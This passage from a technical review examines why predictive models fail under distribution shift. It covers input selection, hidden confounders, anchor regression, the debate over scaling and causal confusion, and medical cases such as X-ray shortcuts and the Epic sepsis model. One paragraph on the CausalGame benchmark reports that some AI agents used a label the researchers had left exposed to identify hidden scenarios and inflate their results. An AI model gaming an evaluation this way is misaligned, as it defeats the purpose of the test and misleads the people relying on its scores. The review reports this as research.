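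Zuo and Wang turn this idea into a method called environment-adaptive covariate selection. It needs labelled data from several training environments.

1. For each candidate set of inputs, fit one predictor to the pooled training data.
2. In each training environment, measure the error of every predictor and calculate a summary of the inputs, such as their variances and correlations.
3. Train a selector, such as a decision tree, to choose a predictor with low error from the summary alone.
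4. In a new environment, calculate the same summary from unlabelled inputs and use the predictor that the selector chooses.

The method doesn't need to know which inputs are causes. In simulations of the model above, it generally kept the proxy where it improved predictions and dropped it where it made them worse, even when the shifts in training were weaker than those at test. The method could not learn when to drop the proxy if no training environment had disrupted the proxy. When the outcome was noisy and there were few environments or observations, always keeping the proxy could be better.

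The paper also compares the method with a contextual predictor, a more flexible method that uses the same summary to adjust every coefficient. The table shows expected squared errors in two applications.

| Method | Bicycle hire | Log income |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares with all inputs | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | not tested |
| Choosing inputs by environment | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
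| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

The first application predicts hourly bicycle hire in Washington, D.C., from four weather measurements, treating each of 730 days as an environment. Invariant causal prediction found no stable set of inputs, so it predicted the same value for every hour. Compared with least squares, choosing inputs reduced the error by about 4%, and the contextual predictor reduced it by 13%. The second application uses census records from all the US states and Puerto Rico. The differences between methods there are small compared with the variation between groups of states.

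These applications show that adapting to the environment can help, but they are a weak test of the argument about proxies. All four weather measurements are plausible causes of cycling, and neither application includes a model restricted to known causes.

The contextual predictor's greater flexibility can lead to large errors. When Zuo and Wang used a fixed summary of the census inputs instead of a learned one, its average error almost doubled, to 1.18. Most of the increase came from Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the training states. The contextual predictor's error there was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for selecting inputs and 0.78 for least squares. A selector can choose poorly, but it always uses predictors that fit the pooled data.

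Neither approach can succeed when two different shifts have the same effect on the inputs. Suppose the variance of the worm count rises by 4, while the variance of dose and its covariance with the worm count stay the same. Fertility may vary more in the new district, or the agency's staff may be counting less carefully. If the average count rises by 2, the soil may be better, or the staff may have started counting smaller worms.

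| What changed | Effect on the recorded inputs | Error using dose | Error using dose and worms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility varies more (extra variance of 4) | Variance of worms rises by 4 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Counting is less accurate (extra variance of 4) | Variance of worms rises by 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average fertility is higher by 2 | Average of worms rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Staff count 2 more worms on every plot | Average of worms rises by 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

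The joint distribution of dose and worms is the same within each pair, so no summary of it can show whether to use the worm count. To find out, someone would have to measure some yields or ask how the staff counted the worms.

### Hidden confounding as an explanation

Reddy and colleagues offer a broader explanation of Nastl and Hardt's results, attributing them to hidden confounders whose distribution changes between environments. They argue that extra inputs help because they carry information about these confounders, and support this with theory, simulations and tests on eight of the same datasets.

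The theoretical claim is that if environments differ only in the distribution of the hidden confounder u, adding an informative non-causal input always makes p(y|x) more stable. In the simulation, adding more proxies for u reduced both the change in p(y|x) and the prediction error, as it does with the repeated measurements of fertility.

But the claim is not true in general. Suppose that u is 0 or 1 with equal probability in one environment, and 2 or 3 with equal probability in another. The outcome y is 1 when u is odd and 0 otherwise, and the proxy is 1 when u is 1 or 2 and 0 otherwise. Without the proxy, the probability that y is 1 is 0.5 in both environments. But y always equals the proxy in the first environment and never does in the second. Adding the proxy therefore makes a stable relationship unstable, even though the proxy determines y within each environment.

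The May 2025 version of their paper gives the following average accuracies in new environments for the real datasets. Group DRO is a method for minimising the error in the worst training environment.

| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
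| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Adding the arguably causal inputs to the causal ones improved XGBoost by 6.8 percentage points, but adding the rest improved it by only 0.3 more. Three of the other four methods did slightly worse with all the inputs than with just the causal and arguably causal ones. These figures are therefore good evidence against leaving out arguably causal inputs, but little evidence for adding inputs that are clearly not causes. They are averages over five random choices of settings, which may explain some of the poor results for IRM and V-REx.

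The inference from these datasets to hidden confounding is the weakest part of the argument. It rests on the finding that p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) all differ between environments. A change in the mechanism of y, or separate changes in the causes of y, could also explain this finding. Suppose that farmers in a new district still assign fertiliser by lottery but use higher doses, and that hail is twice as common there. All four distributions change, although nothing affects both dose and yield.

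There is also a problem with the measurements. The paper measures each change by how much information a variable carries about the environment. An outcome with two possible values can carry at most one bit, but for seven of the eight datasets the estimated change in p(y|x) is between 1.88 and 2.13. The estimates also contradict one another. Writing I for information and E for the environment, the rules of probability require that

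I(y; E) + I(x; E | y) = I(x; E) + I(y; E | x)

because both sides measure what x and y together reveal about the environment. For the food stamps dataset, the left side is 0.030 + 0.126 = 0.156 and the right side is 0.108 + 2.118 = 2.226. If the other three estimates are correct, the last term should be 0.048 instead of 2.118. The same calculation gives a positive number for every dataset, from 0.02 to 0.42, so p(y|x) may well differ in all of them, but by much less than the paper reports.

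As further support, Reddy and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest confounders. One suggestion was that a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that such a confounder explains the results. Extra inputs can also help when there is no hidden confounder, because an effect of y carries information about the noise in y.

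Even so, incomplete inputs are a reasonable explanation for at least some of Nastl and Hardt's results. Survey and hospital records rarely contain every cause of an outcome, and some of the other inputs are probably related to the missing causes.

### Anchor regression

Instead of deciding whether to include an input, a forecaster can adjust how much weight it receives. Anchor regression, the method for linear models mentioned earlier, does this with the help of a recorded variable called the anchor. If the anchor is simply the name of the environment, the method chooses the coefficients that minimise the average over environments of

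variance of the errors + γ × (average error)²

With γ = 1 this is the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is least squares. A larger γ penalises predictions that are too high in some environments and too low in others, which protects against larger shifts of the kind seen in training.

Suppose the agency trains on many districts whose average fertility varies with variance 1, while fertility also varies with variance 1 within each district. For any γ, the best predictor has the form (1 + b) × dose + b × worms, with

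b = (1 + γ)/(2 + γ)

The table gives expected squared errors in a new district for three values of γ.

| New district | Dose only | γ = 1 | γ = 8 | Very large γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fertility is typical | 2 | 1.56 | 1.82 | 2 |
| Average fertility is higher by 2 | 6 | 2 | 1.86 | 2 |
| Average fertility is higher by 4 | 18 | 3.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Worm counts have extra noise of variance 4 | 2 | 3.33 | 5.06 | 6 |

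As γ grows, the predictor approaches 2 × dose + worms. In the limit, fertility cancels out of the error, leaving only n − m. So relying more on the non-causal input, the opposite of what the causal policy recommends, makes this predictor more robust. But it is protected only against changes like those between the training districts. Worm counts were equally accurate in all of those districts, and a larger γ makes the predictor more vulnerable to inaccurate counts.

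In practice, the data may give no reason to choose a large γ. Zuo and Wang selected γ by testing on held-out days in the bicycle data and got γ = 1 every time, so anchor regression had almost the same error as least squares. On the census data, its error was slightly lower, at 0.6153 compared with 0.6165 for least squares. They also describe an extension by Oberst and colleagues (2021) for cases where the anchor is unrecorded but has noisy proxies. A forecaster who knows the mean and covariance of the coming shift can tailor this version to it.

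### Adapting to a change in the hidden cause

If the link between the proxy and the hidden cause is stable, unlabelled data can do more than show whether to use the proxy. Suppose the agency trains in one district and finds that the average worm count in a new one is higher by 2, while the average dose is the same. If fertility is responsible, the average fertility must also be higher by 2. The best prediction is then

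1.5 × dose + 0.5 × worms + 1

which has an expected squared error of 1.5, the same as in the original district. Without the added 1, the error would be 2.5. But if staff have merely started counting smaller worms, the corrected predictions are too high by 2 and the error is 5.5. That is much worse than making no correction, and also worse than ignoring the worms.

Prashant and colleagues apply the same idea to hidden groups, using the reweighting formula from the ice-cream example. If a proxy is available during training, they train a network to predict it from x through a small number of hidden groups, which gives an estimate of p(u|x). They then train a separate predictor of y for each group and average the predictions, weighted by p(u|x). To find the new group sizes for the formula, they use Lipton and colleagues' method for label shift.

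The proxy must be unrelated to x once the group is known and must distinguish between all the groups. Earlier methods, including one from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, needed more recorded variables.

Prashant and colleagues tested the method on US census data, hiding a variable from the models and then changing its distribution. The table shows accuracy in the new environment. The method used a proxy in the first three tasks and unlabelled data from several environments in the other two.

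| Outcome to predict | Hidden variable | ERM | IRM | Adjusting for hidden groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | disability | 67.0% | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Public health insurance | age | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Commute of over 20 minutes | state | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |
| Income | state | 80.5% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| Same address as a year ago | state | 75.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |

The method had the highest accuracy in every task, even though IRM and V-REx had access to the hidden groups during training. Its lead was sometimes small, as on employment, where V-REx reached 70.2%.

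However, the shifts suited the method. In the first three tasks, one group fell from 95% of the training data to 5% of the test data, and two of these tasks used artificial proxies. The researchers created the shifts by changing how common each group was, so the relationships within each group stayed the same, as the method requires. These tests therefore don't show how the method would perform if the inputs also came from a different questionnaire or measuring device, which could change p(x|u).

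## Whether larger models and more varied data remove the problem

Most of the models discussed so far are small and learn from one kind of record. The largest language models learn from a very wide range of text, so their training data might cover nearly every environment where they are used.

### The argument against relying on scale

In *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, Kirk and Krueger (2022) argued that covering every environment would not be enough. They use "scaling" to mean training ever larger networks by ERM, with a simple loss, on ever more data collected in advance. They call a model causally confused if it is wrong about what causes what.

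Their example is the one with shorts, ice cream and unrecorded sunshine. In their version, a person in shorts buys an ice cream with probability 0.9 if it is sunny and 0.25 if it isn't, so a model that doesn't receive the weather learns

p(ice cream | shorts) = 0.25 + 0.65 × p(sun | shorts)

The last term depends on the mix of places in the data, and adding data from the target town only changes the average. Kirk and Krueger conclude that without environment labels, ERM always learns a causally confused model.

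The formula in their post uses p(sun) where it should use p(sun | shorts). As printed, it gives the probability of buying an ice cream when someone else decides who wears shorts. Correcting this makes their conclusion slightly stronger, because two towns with the same climate but different fashions also need different predictions.

The second half of the argument is that a model trained to predict may later have to act or give advice, and its actions then change how x arises. In the earlier example of the southern town, the probability of buying an ice cream is 0.544 for people wearing shorts and 0.191 for everyone else. If a seller handed out shorts on this basis, the overall probability of buying an ice cream would stay at 0.35.

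The core of the argument is correct, because a larger network is still trained to estimate the pooled p(y|x). But this matters only if the hidden cause can't be reliably inferred from x. Kirk and Krueger assume that it can't, and describe this as the model being unable to reach zero training loss.

Training loss is a poor guide to whether p(y | x) will stay stable when conditions change. On the farm where a lottery sets the dose, hail keeps the loss above zero, yet p(yield | dose) is stable if hail is equally common everywhere. If everyone wore shorts and bought ice cream on sunny days and did neither on other days, a model could predict ice cream sales from shorts with zero loss, even though handing out shorts would not increase sales.

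### When the inputs reveal the hidden cause

One reply to the post, *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, objects that a deep network can infer hidden variables, such as a common cause of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream. Kirk and Krueger answer that a network can form such hypotheses but can't determine which are right without environment labels or data from interventions.

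For prediction, the network may not need to know. With two towns, the pooled prediction for a case in the north is wrong by

p(south | x) × (southern probability − northern probability)

For a person in shorts, the error is 0.726 × 0.209, or 0.152. If x also contained a street name or local slang, p(south | x) would be lower for northern cases. The error falls below 0.01 once p(south | x) is below about 0.05. Adding such details to x works without environment labels, but only for towns in the training data.

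Inputs that reveal the weather itself are more useful because they also help in new towns. Suppose that in both towns, sunglasses and sun cream are each ten times as common on sunny days as on other days, and that each is independent of everything else given the weather. The table shows the correct probability of an ice cream for a person with all the listed items.

| Recorded items | South | North | Difference |
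|---|---|---|---|
| Shorts | 0.544 | 0.335 | 0.209 |
| Shorts and sunglasses | 0.594 | 0.549 | 0.044 |
| Shorts, sunglasses and sun cream | 0.599 | 0.594 | 0.005 |

With all three items, a model trained only in the south would be almost exactly right about such a person in the north. Its advice would also be less misleading, since adding shorts raises the predicted probability for a southerner with sunglasses and sun cream only from 0.578 to 0.599.

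So the reply is right about prediction when the inputs are rich, and the claim that ERM can *never* avoid the problem is too strong. But the reply doesn't show that inputs are always rich enough. Predictions would still be poor for people with few or conflicting items. The calculation also assumes that sunglasses mean the same thing everywhere. If they became fashionable on cloudy days in the north, the extra input would make the model's predictions worse.

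### Reading several examples before predicting

A single case may say little about its environment, but a group of cases can say a lot. Suppose a model reads what one person wore on each of 25 days in an unnamed town, and there were shorts on 4 of them. If the days are independent, this record is about 115 times as likely in the north as in the south:

(0.17/0.45)⁴ × (0.83/0.55)²¹ ≈ 115

With the record, the best prediction for the next day with shorts is 0.340, close to the correct northern figure of 0.335. Without the record, it is 0.487. The model was given neither the weather nor the name of the town.

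In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) built a training method on this idea and compared it to the way a language model adapts to its prompt. Each training sequence contains inputs from one environment, and the network predicts each input's label from that input and the ones before it. They prove that with no earlier inputs, the ideal predictor is the pooled one. As the number of earlier inputs grows, it approaches the environment's own p(y|x), provided that those inputs reveal whatever matters about the environment.

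The method's test images came from environments absent from training. The last column shows results for a version whose training sequences mixed environments.

| Dataset and environments | ERM | No context | 25 unlabelled examples | 25 examples, mixed in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, different writers | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 81.1% |
| Rotated MNIST, different angles | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% | 92.6% |
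| Camelyon17, different hospitals | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C, different image corruptions | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

Only the first two rows are good evidence that the network inferred the environment. In those rows, accuracy rose when the network received context, and most of the advantage over ERM disappeared when the training sequences were mixed. In the last two rows, nearly all the improvement appeared without any context. Gupta and colleagues think training with context taught the network better features.

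The mixed version also shows that, without environment labels, the method needs information about which training examples belong together. Text often comes grouped this way, since the sentences of a document usually share an author, a date and a place.

Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, worked out when context can help. Two conditions are necessary:

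- The context must say something about the environment that x alone does not.
- The environment must say something about y that x alone does not.

If the context identifies the environment completely, the second condition is also sufficient. Under covariate shift, that condition fails, so context cannot improve predictions. On PACS, the first condition fails because a single picture shows whether it is a photograph, painting, cartoon or sketch. As expected from the theory, context did not improve predictions on this dataset.

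An unfamiliar environment is harder because unlabelled context has the same limits as any other unlabelled data. Gupta and colleagues prove a theorem for features that are normally distributed within each class, like the earlier blood measurement. It guarantees correct predictions if the new environment is more like some training environment than like any training environment with its labels swapped.

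Context may at least show that an environment is new. Müller and colleagues tried this on Colored MNIST with a system that used the ordinary model if a set of images looked familiar and a model based on shape if it didn't.

| Model | Familiar environments | Reversed colours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Based on shape | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Switching, judging by a set of images | 84.1% | 73.1% |
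| Switching, judging by one image | 84.0% | 14.0% |

A set in which colour and shape usually disagree is unusual in either environment, though a single green 7 is not. The experiment started with the shape model already available, so it solved only the problem of when to switch to it. In a test on bicycle hire, a model trained on spring, summer and autumn perfectly identified winter as new, but its squared error was still 5.7 in winter, compared with 2.1 in the familiar seasons.

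### What an adaptable agent must know

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that copes with many distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. They did not study what training produces.

The agent makes one decision based on what it can observe, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Someone changes the environment and tells the agent exactly what changed. The changes can include fixing a variable at some value, shifting it, swapping its values, and choosing at random between such interventions. The agent's regret is the best possible expected utility minus its own.

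If the agent has zero regret under all these changes, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If its regret is small, its decisions determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, anyone with the causal model could work out the best decisions.

The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. To see how, suppose an agent in the southern town bets on whether a person will have an ice cream. It sees nothing beforehand, but it knows that with probability r someone will make the person wear shorts, and otherwise someone will give the person an ice cream. The probability of an ice cream is

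(1 − r) + 0.35r = 1 − 0.65r

This falls below one half when r passes 0.769, so the best agent switches its bet there. An observer could calculate from the switching point that p(ice cream | do(shorts)) is 0.35. An agent that used the correlation, 0.544, would never switch, and at r = 1 it would win 35% of its bets instead of 65%.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The decision affects the utility but not the rest of the environment. This covers prediction, but not an agent whose actions change what happens next.
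- Some variable that matters to the utility is hidden from the agent.
- Each variable has a finite number of possible values.
- The environment is not one of the rare cases in which influences cancel exactly.

Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that change their environment, but this theorem doesn't cover them. That is a considerable gap, because Kirk and Krueger worried most about using models to act in the world.

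The theorem also doesn't show that any kind of training will produce an adaptable agent, and the paper's own example of fever and flu suggests that some training won't. Suppose a drug removes the fever of every patient in the clinic's table. If flu causes fever, 20% of patients still have flu. If fever caused flu, the share would fall to about 7%. The table fits both causal graphs, so an agent that had learned only from the table could not be sure of choosing well. Adapting to every such change requires knowledge of causes, which the agent would have to get from something other than the table. An agent that copes with fewer kinds of change may need only part of that knowledge.

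### Causal knowledge in text, and fine-tuning

Several people who commented on Kirk and Krueger's post argued that a language model could learn about causation from reading. Text contains particular facts and also general statements about causation, such as that the moon causes tides. Most people also learn science from books rather than from their own experiments.

There is a good case that data collected in advance can teach causes. A medical textbook reports the results of interventions, even though the model that reads it never intervenes. A sentence stating that fever is a symptom of flu also gives the direction of causation, which can't be determined from the clinic's table. Kirk and Krueger accept that models will probably learn to imitate human discussion of causes, and that this takes some causal reasoning, but they doubt that models will apply that reasoning reliably.

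General knowledge also doesn't include local facts. A model may know that sunny weather increases ice cream sales without knowing how often it is sunny in a particular town, or whether it was sunny on the day in question. One commenter noted that even a model that understood causal inference methods might lack the data to use them.

Better compression doesn't generally make larger models drop spurious patterns, contrary to the same commenter's suggestion. In the records from the south, knowing whether a person wore shorts saves about 0.1 bits per day in describing ice-cream sales, so a good compressor uses it. The saving disappears only if other inputs already reveal the weather.

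Another reply is that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen data, can correct whatever the initial training got wrong. Kirk and Krueger thought this was the most uncertain part of their case, but they answered that fine-tuning with empirical risk minimization (ERM) may teach the model the new environment's spurious correlations.

After fine-tuning on enough northern data, the southern model would predict a 0.335 chance of a sale with shorts and 0.112 without, which is correct in the north. These predictions would still make it look as if shorts triple the chance of a sale. To learn that shorts have no effect, the model would need records of days when someone handed them out, or a written explanation. Fine-tuning on observational data alone can therefore correct a model's predictions for a known environment, but it doesn't make the model reliable for advice about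 actions.

Fine-tuning may do more than swap one shortcut for another. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images, using 124 spurious patterns, and found that even the best models of the time often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on artificial examples improved performance on patterns not in those examples, but it lowered overall performance, as we would expect if the shortcuts had often been useful.

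### Whether larger language models rely less on shortcuts

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models confuse the form of a sentence with its topic. They fine-tuned three sizes of the OLMo-2 model on about 21,600 statements of fact. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a film's genre, had its own sequence of parts of speech. They then asked the models for the same facts in a form that belonged to another topic.

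| Model size (parameters) | Score, usual form | Score, another subject's form | Score, free rewording of the usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Larger models handled rewording much better, but not a form borrowed from another subject. Replacing key words with their opposites hardly changed the scores, which stayed at 0.90 or above as long as the form was the usual one.

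The design partly explains the result. Shaib and colleagues used neutral phrases indicating only that two things were associated, so apart from the names, the form was the only clue to which fact a sentence was about. Using that clue would help a model of any size identify the fact.

They also tested finished models on existing tasks. When they replaced words with synonyms in a tweet-sentiment task, GPT-4o scored 0.69 on forms they classed as familiar and 0.36 on others. But they classed a form as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording. Such prompts are likely to be easier for the model, so some gap would appear even without a link between form and subject. They say they don't know whether GPT-4o trained on these tasks, and they did not test reasoning models.

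Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, planted a correlation between surnames and personal facts. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability ρ; otherwise, the attribute was random. They trained models with between 100 million and 1 billion parameters on half of these people, and taught them to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people.

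As ρ rose, the models recalled fewer facts about people in their training data and more often invented facts about people who were not in it. Larger models did no better. Methods for detecting false answers also became less accurate, because the models were confident in guesses that fitted the surname. Some of that confidence is reasonable. If ρ is 0.9 and a person outside the training data comes from the same population, a guess based on the surname is right at least 90% of the time. The model's error is stating a likely guess as a known fact.

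Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in finished models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They asked the models factual questions and measured how often the names in a question and its answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Models were more confident and more consistent when this overlap was high, even when they were wrong. For two smaller open models, most detection methods were barely better than chance on the group of questions with the most overlap. But overlap is an imprecise measure of spurious correlation, because names also appear together when the answer is correct.

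These two comparisons of model size stop at 13 billion parameters, far below the largest models. They show that making a model moderately larger doesn't remove a shortcut that helps on the training data, but they don't show what happens at larger scales.

### Models that experiment and act

A more direct test is whether a capable model can find a hidden cause when it is free to experiment. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 30 language-model agents designed drones. Each agent could send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design, which was then tested on 1,000 drones.

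The 14 scenarios contain traps. In one family, a working antenna makes a drone easier for the enemy to detect, so the drones that return tend to have damaged antennas. An agent that takes this damage as a sign of weakness will strengthen the antenna and lose more drones. In another, hidden electromagnetic interference affects both how high drones fly and whether they fail, which creates a misleading correlation between altitude and survival.

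The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, achieved 68.0% survival, while the best possible designs achieve 78% to 85%. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the agent's written report. More computation for reasoning brought no consistent benefit. Better software around the model raised survival but did not improve the explanations.

Poor causal reasoning doesn't explain all of the shortfall in survival. If an agent sends batches of 20 and the true survival rate is 70%, the standard error for each batch is about 10 percentage points, so even a careful experimenter would sometimes miss the best design. Sampling error is less likely to account for the low marks for explanation. Chen and colleagues also found that agents often abandoned correct designs they had already tried. These scores come from one generation of models, and the stronger models released since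 may do better.

Some agents also searched the simulator's interface and identified the hidden scenario from a label the researchers had left exposed. This shortcut raised survival by 18.5 percentage points on the affected trials, until the researchers removed the label.

Reward models, which learn to predict what people prefer so that another model can be trained on their scores, face a similar problem. Training pushes the second model toward outputs that score well, and these may be unlike anything people rated. Kirk and Krueger discuss an early study in which reward models for simulated robots led to poor behaviour. They caution against applying this result to large language models, because the study's reward models had little data and no earlier training.

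Results are mixed for models that learn by copying human or expert actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving such a model more information could make it perform worse. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters to play video games, using more than 8,300 hours of human play. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, they report that more data and deeper networks made the models' behaviour depend more on the true causes, at least for some types of causal reasoning.

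Larger models and more varied data can help when the data contain enough information to separate the causes from everything else. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) studied simulated control tasks in which a hidden variable confounds the expert's actions. When the hidden variable's distribution changed, every method that used all the recorded variables fell to nearly 0% success. Versions that chose their inputs using the causal graph generally kept much more of their performance, although one of them failed completely on the hardest mazes.

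## What this means for putting a predictive model into use

Many of the best-documented cases of models doing worse in use than in development come from medicine. Most studies of these cases report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

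### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. The table shows how well a network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images performed on new images.

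| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did no worse in Indiana than at either of the hospitals that had supplied its training data, so the fall in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 doesn't show that it failed to transfer. The 0.931 was high because the test mixed patients from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. The network could easily have learned such a rule, since another network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image were one clue, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital.

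The hospital therefore affects both how an image looks and how likely it is to be labelled pneumonia. To test whether networks use this, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at those hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
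|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The evidence that the shortcut made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap. It is also unclear why the original pneumonia rates differed so much. One possible reason is that many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department. Another is that the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

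A model trained and used in one hospital can still learn spurious correlations. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency X-rays from those taken on the wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

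### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers at the University of Michigan found an AUC of 0.63 when they tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Only 12% of the patients the model flagged went on to have sepsis.

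The two figures measure different outcomes, so the gap between them can't simply be blamed on a shift between hospitals. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. One member of the team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about the definition and timing of sepsis.

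*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the timing matters. It evaluates a model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and changes only which of the model's predictions are counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
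| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians had also ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they suspect an infection. These orders are an effect of the developing illness, and they predict sepsis well in completed records. But a doctor who doesn't yet suspect sepsis hasn't ordered antibiotics, so the model lacks this input when a warning would be most useful.

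It is less certain how much of the failure comes from these inputs, because early predictions are also based on less data. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no clinicians' orders, and its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, under the same restriction. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so much of that fall would probably have happened without these inputs. According to Becker's, Epic responded that other organisations had used the model with different workflows and published positive effects on patients.

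### The current version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had trained it locally.

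| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across those sites. Nobody tested the new version there without local training, so we can't tell how much that training helped. The alert threshold doesn't carry over from one site to another, since a threshold of 14 in Michigan catches the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory.

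Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital, which was more common at Emory and MetroHealth. This is plausible, but four sites are too few to separate this explanation from other differences between the hospitals. The study also excluded patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan these were 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

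In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version during 198,494 patient visits at nine hospitals, without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

The middle figure is for the definition used in training, and it partly reflects the same mixing of groups as in the X-ray study. About two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and 0.3% of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the department, 10% had sepsis and the AUC was only 0.75. A hospital that mainly wants to rank admitted patients should expect an AUC closer to 0.75 than to 0.89.

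The AUC also fell to 0.75 when counting only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. Counting only those before the first blood culture or antibiotic made no difference. This is limited reassurance because sepsis, under this definition, begins when a clinician orders one of them, so the main analysis had already left out most later predictions.

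### Why a good predictor can be a bad guide to action

In the 1990s, researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, hoping that low-risk patients could be treated at home. One model learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. These patients did die at a lower rate in the records, because doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and often sent them straight to intensive care, which was very effective.

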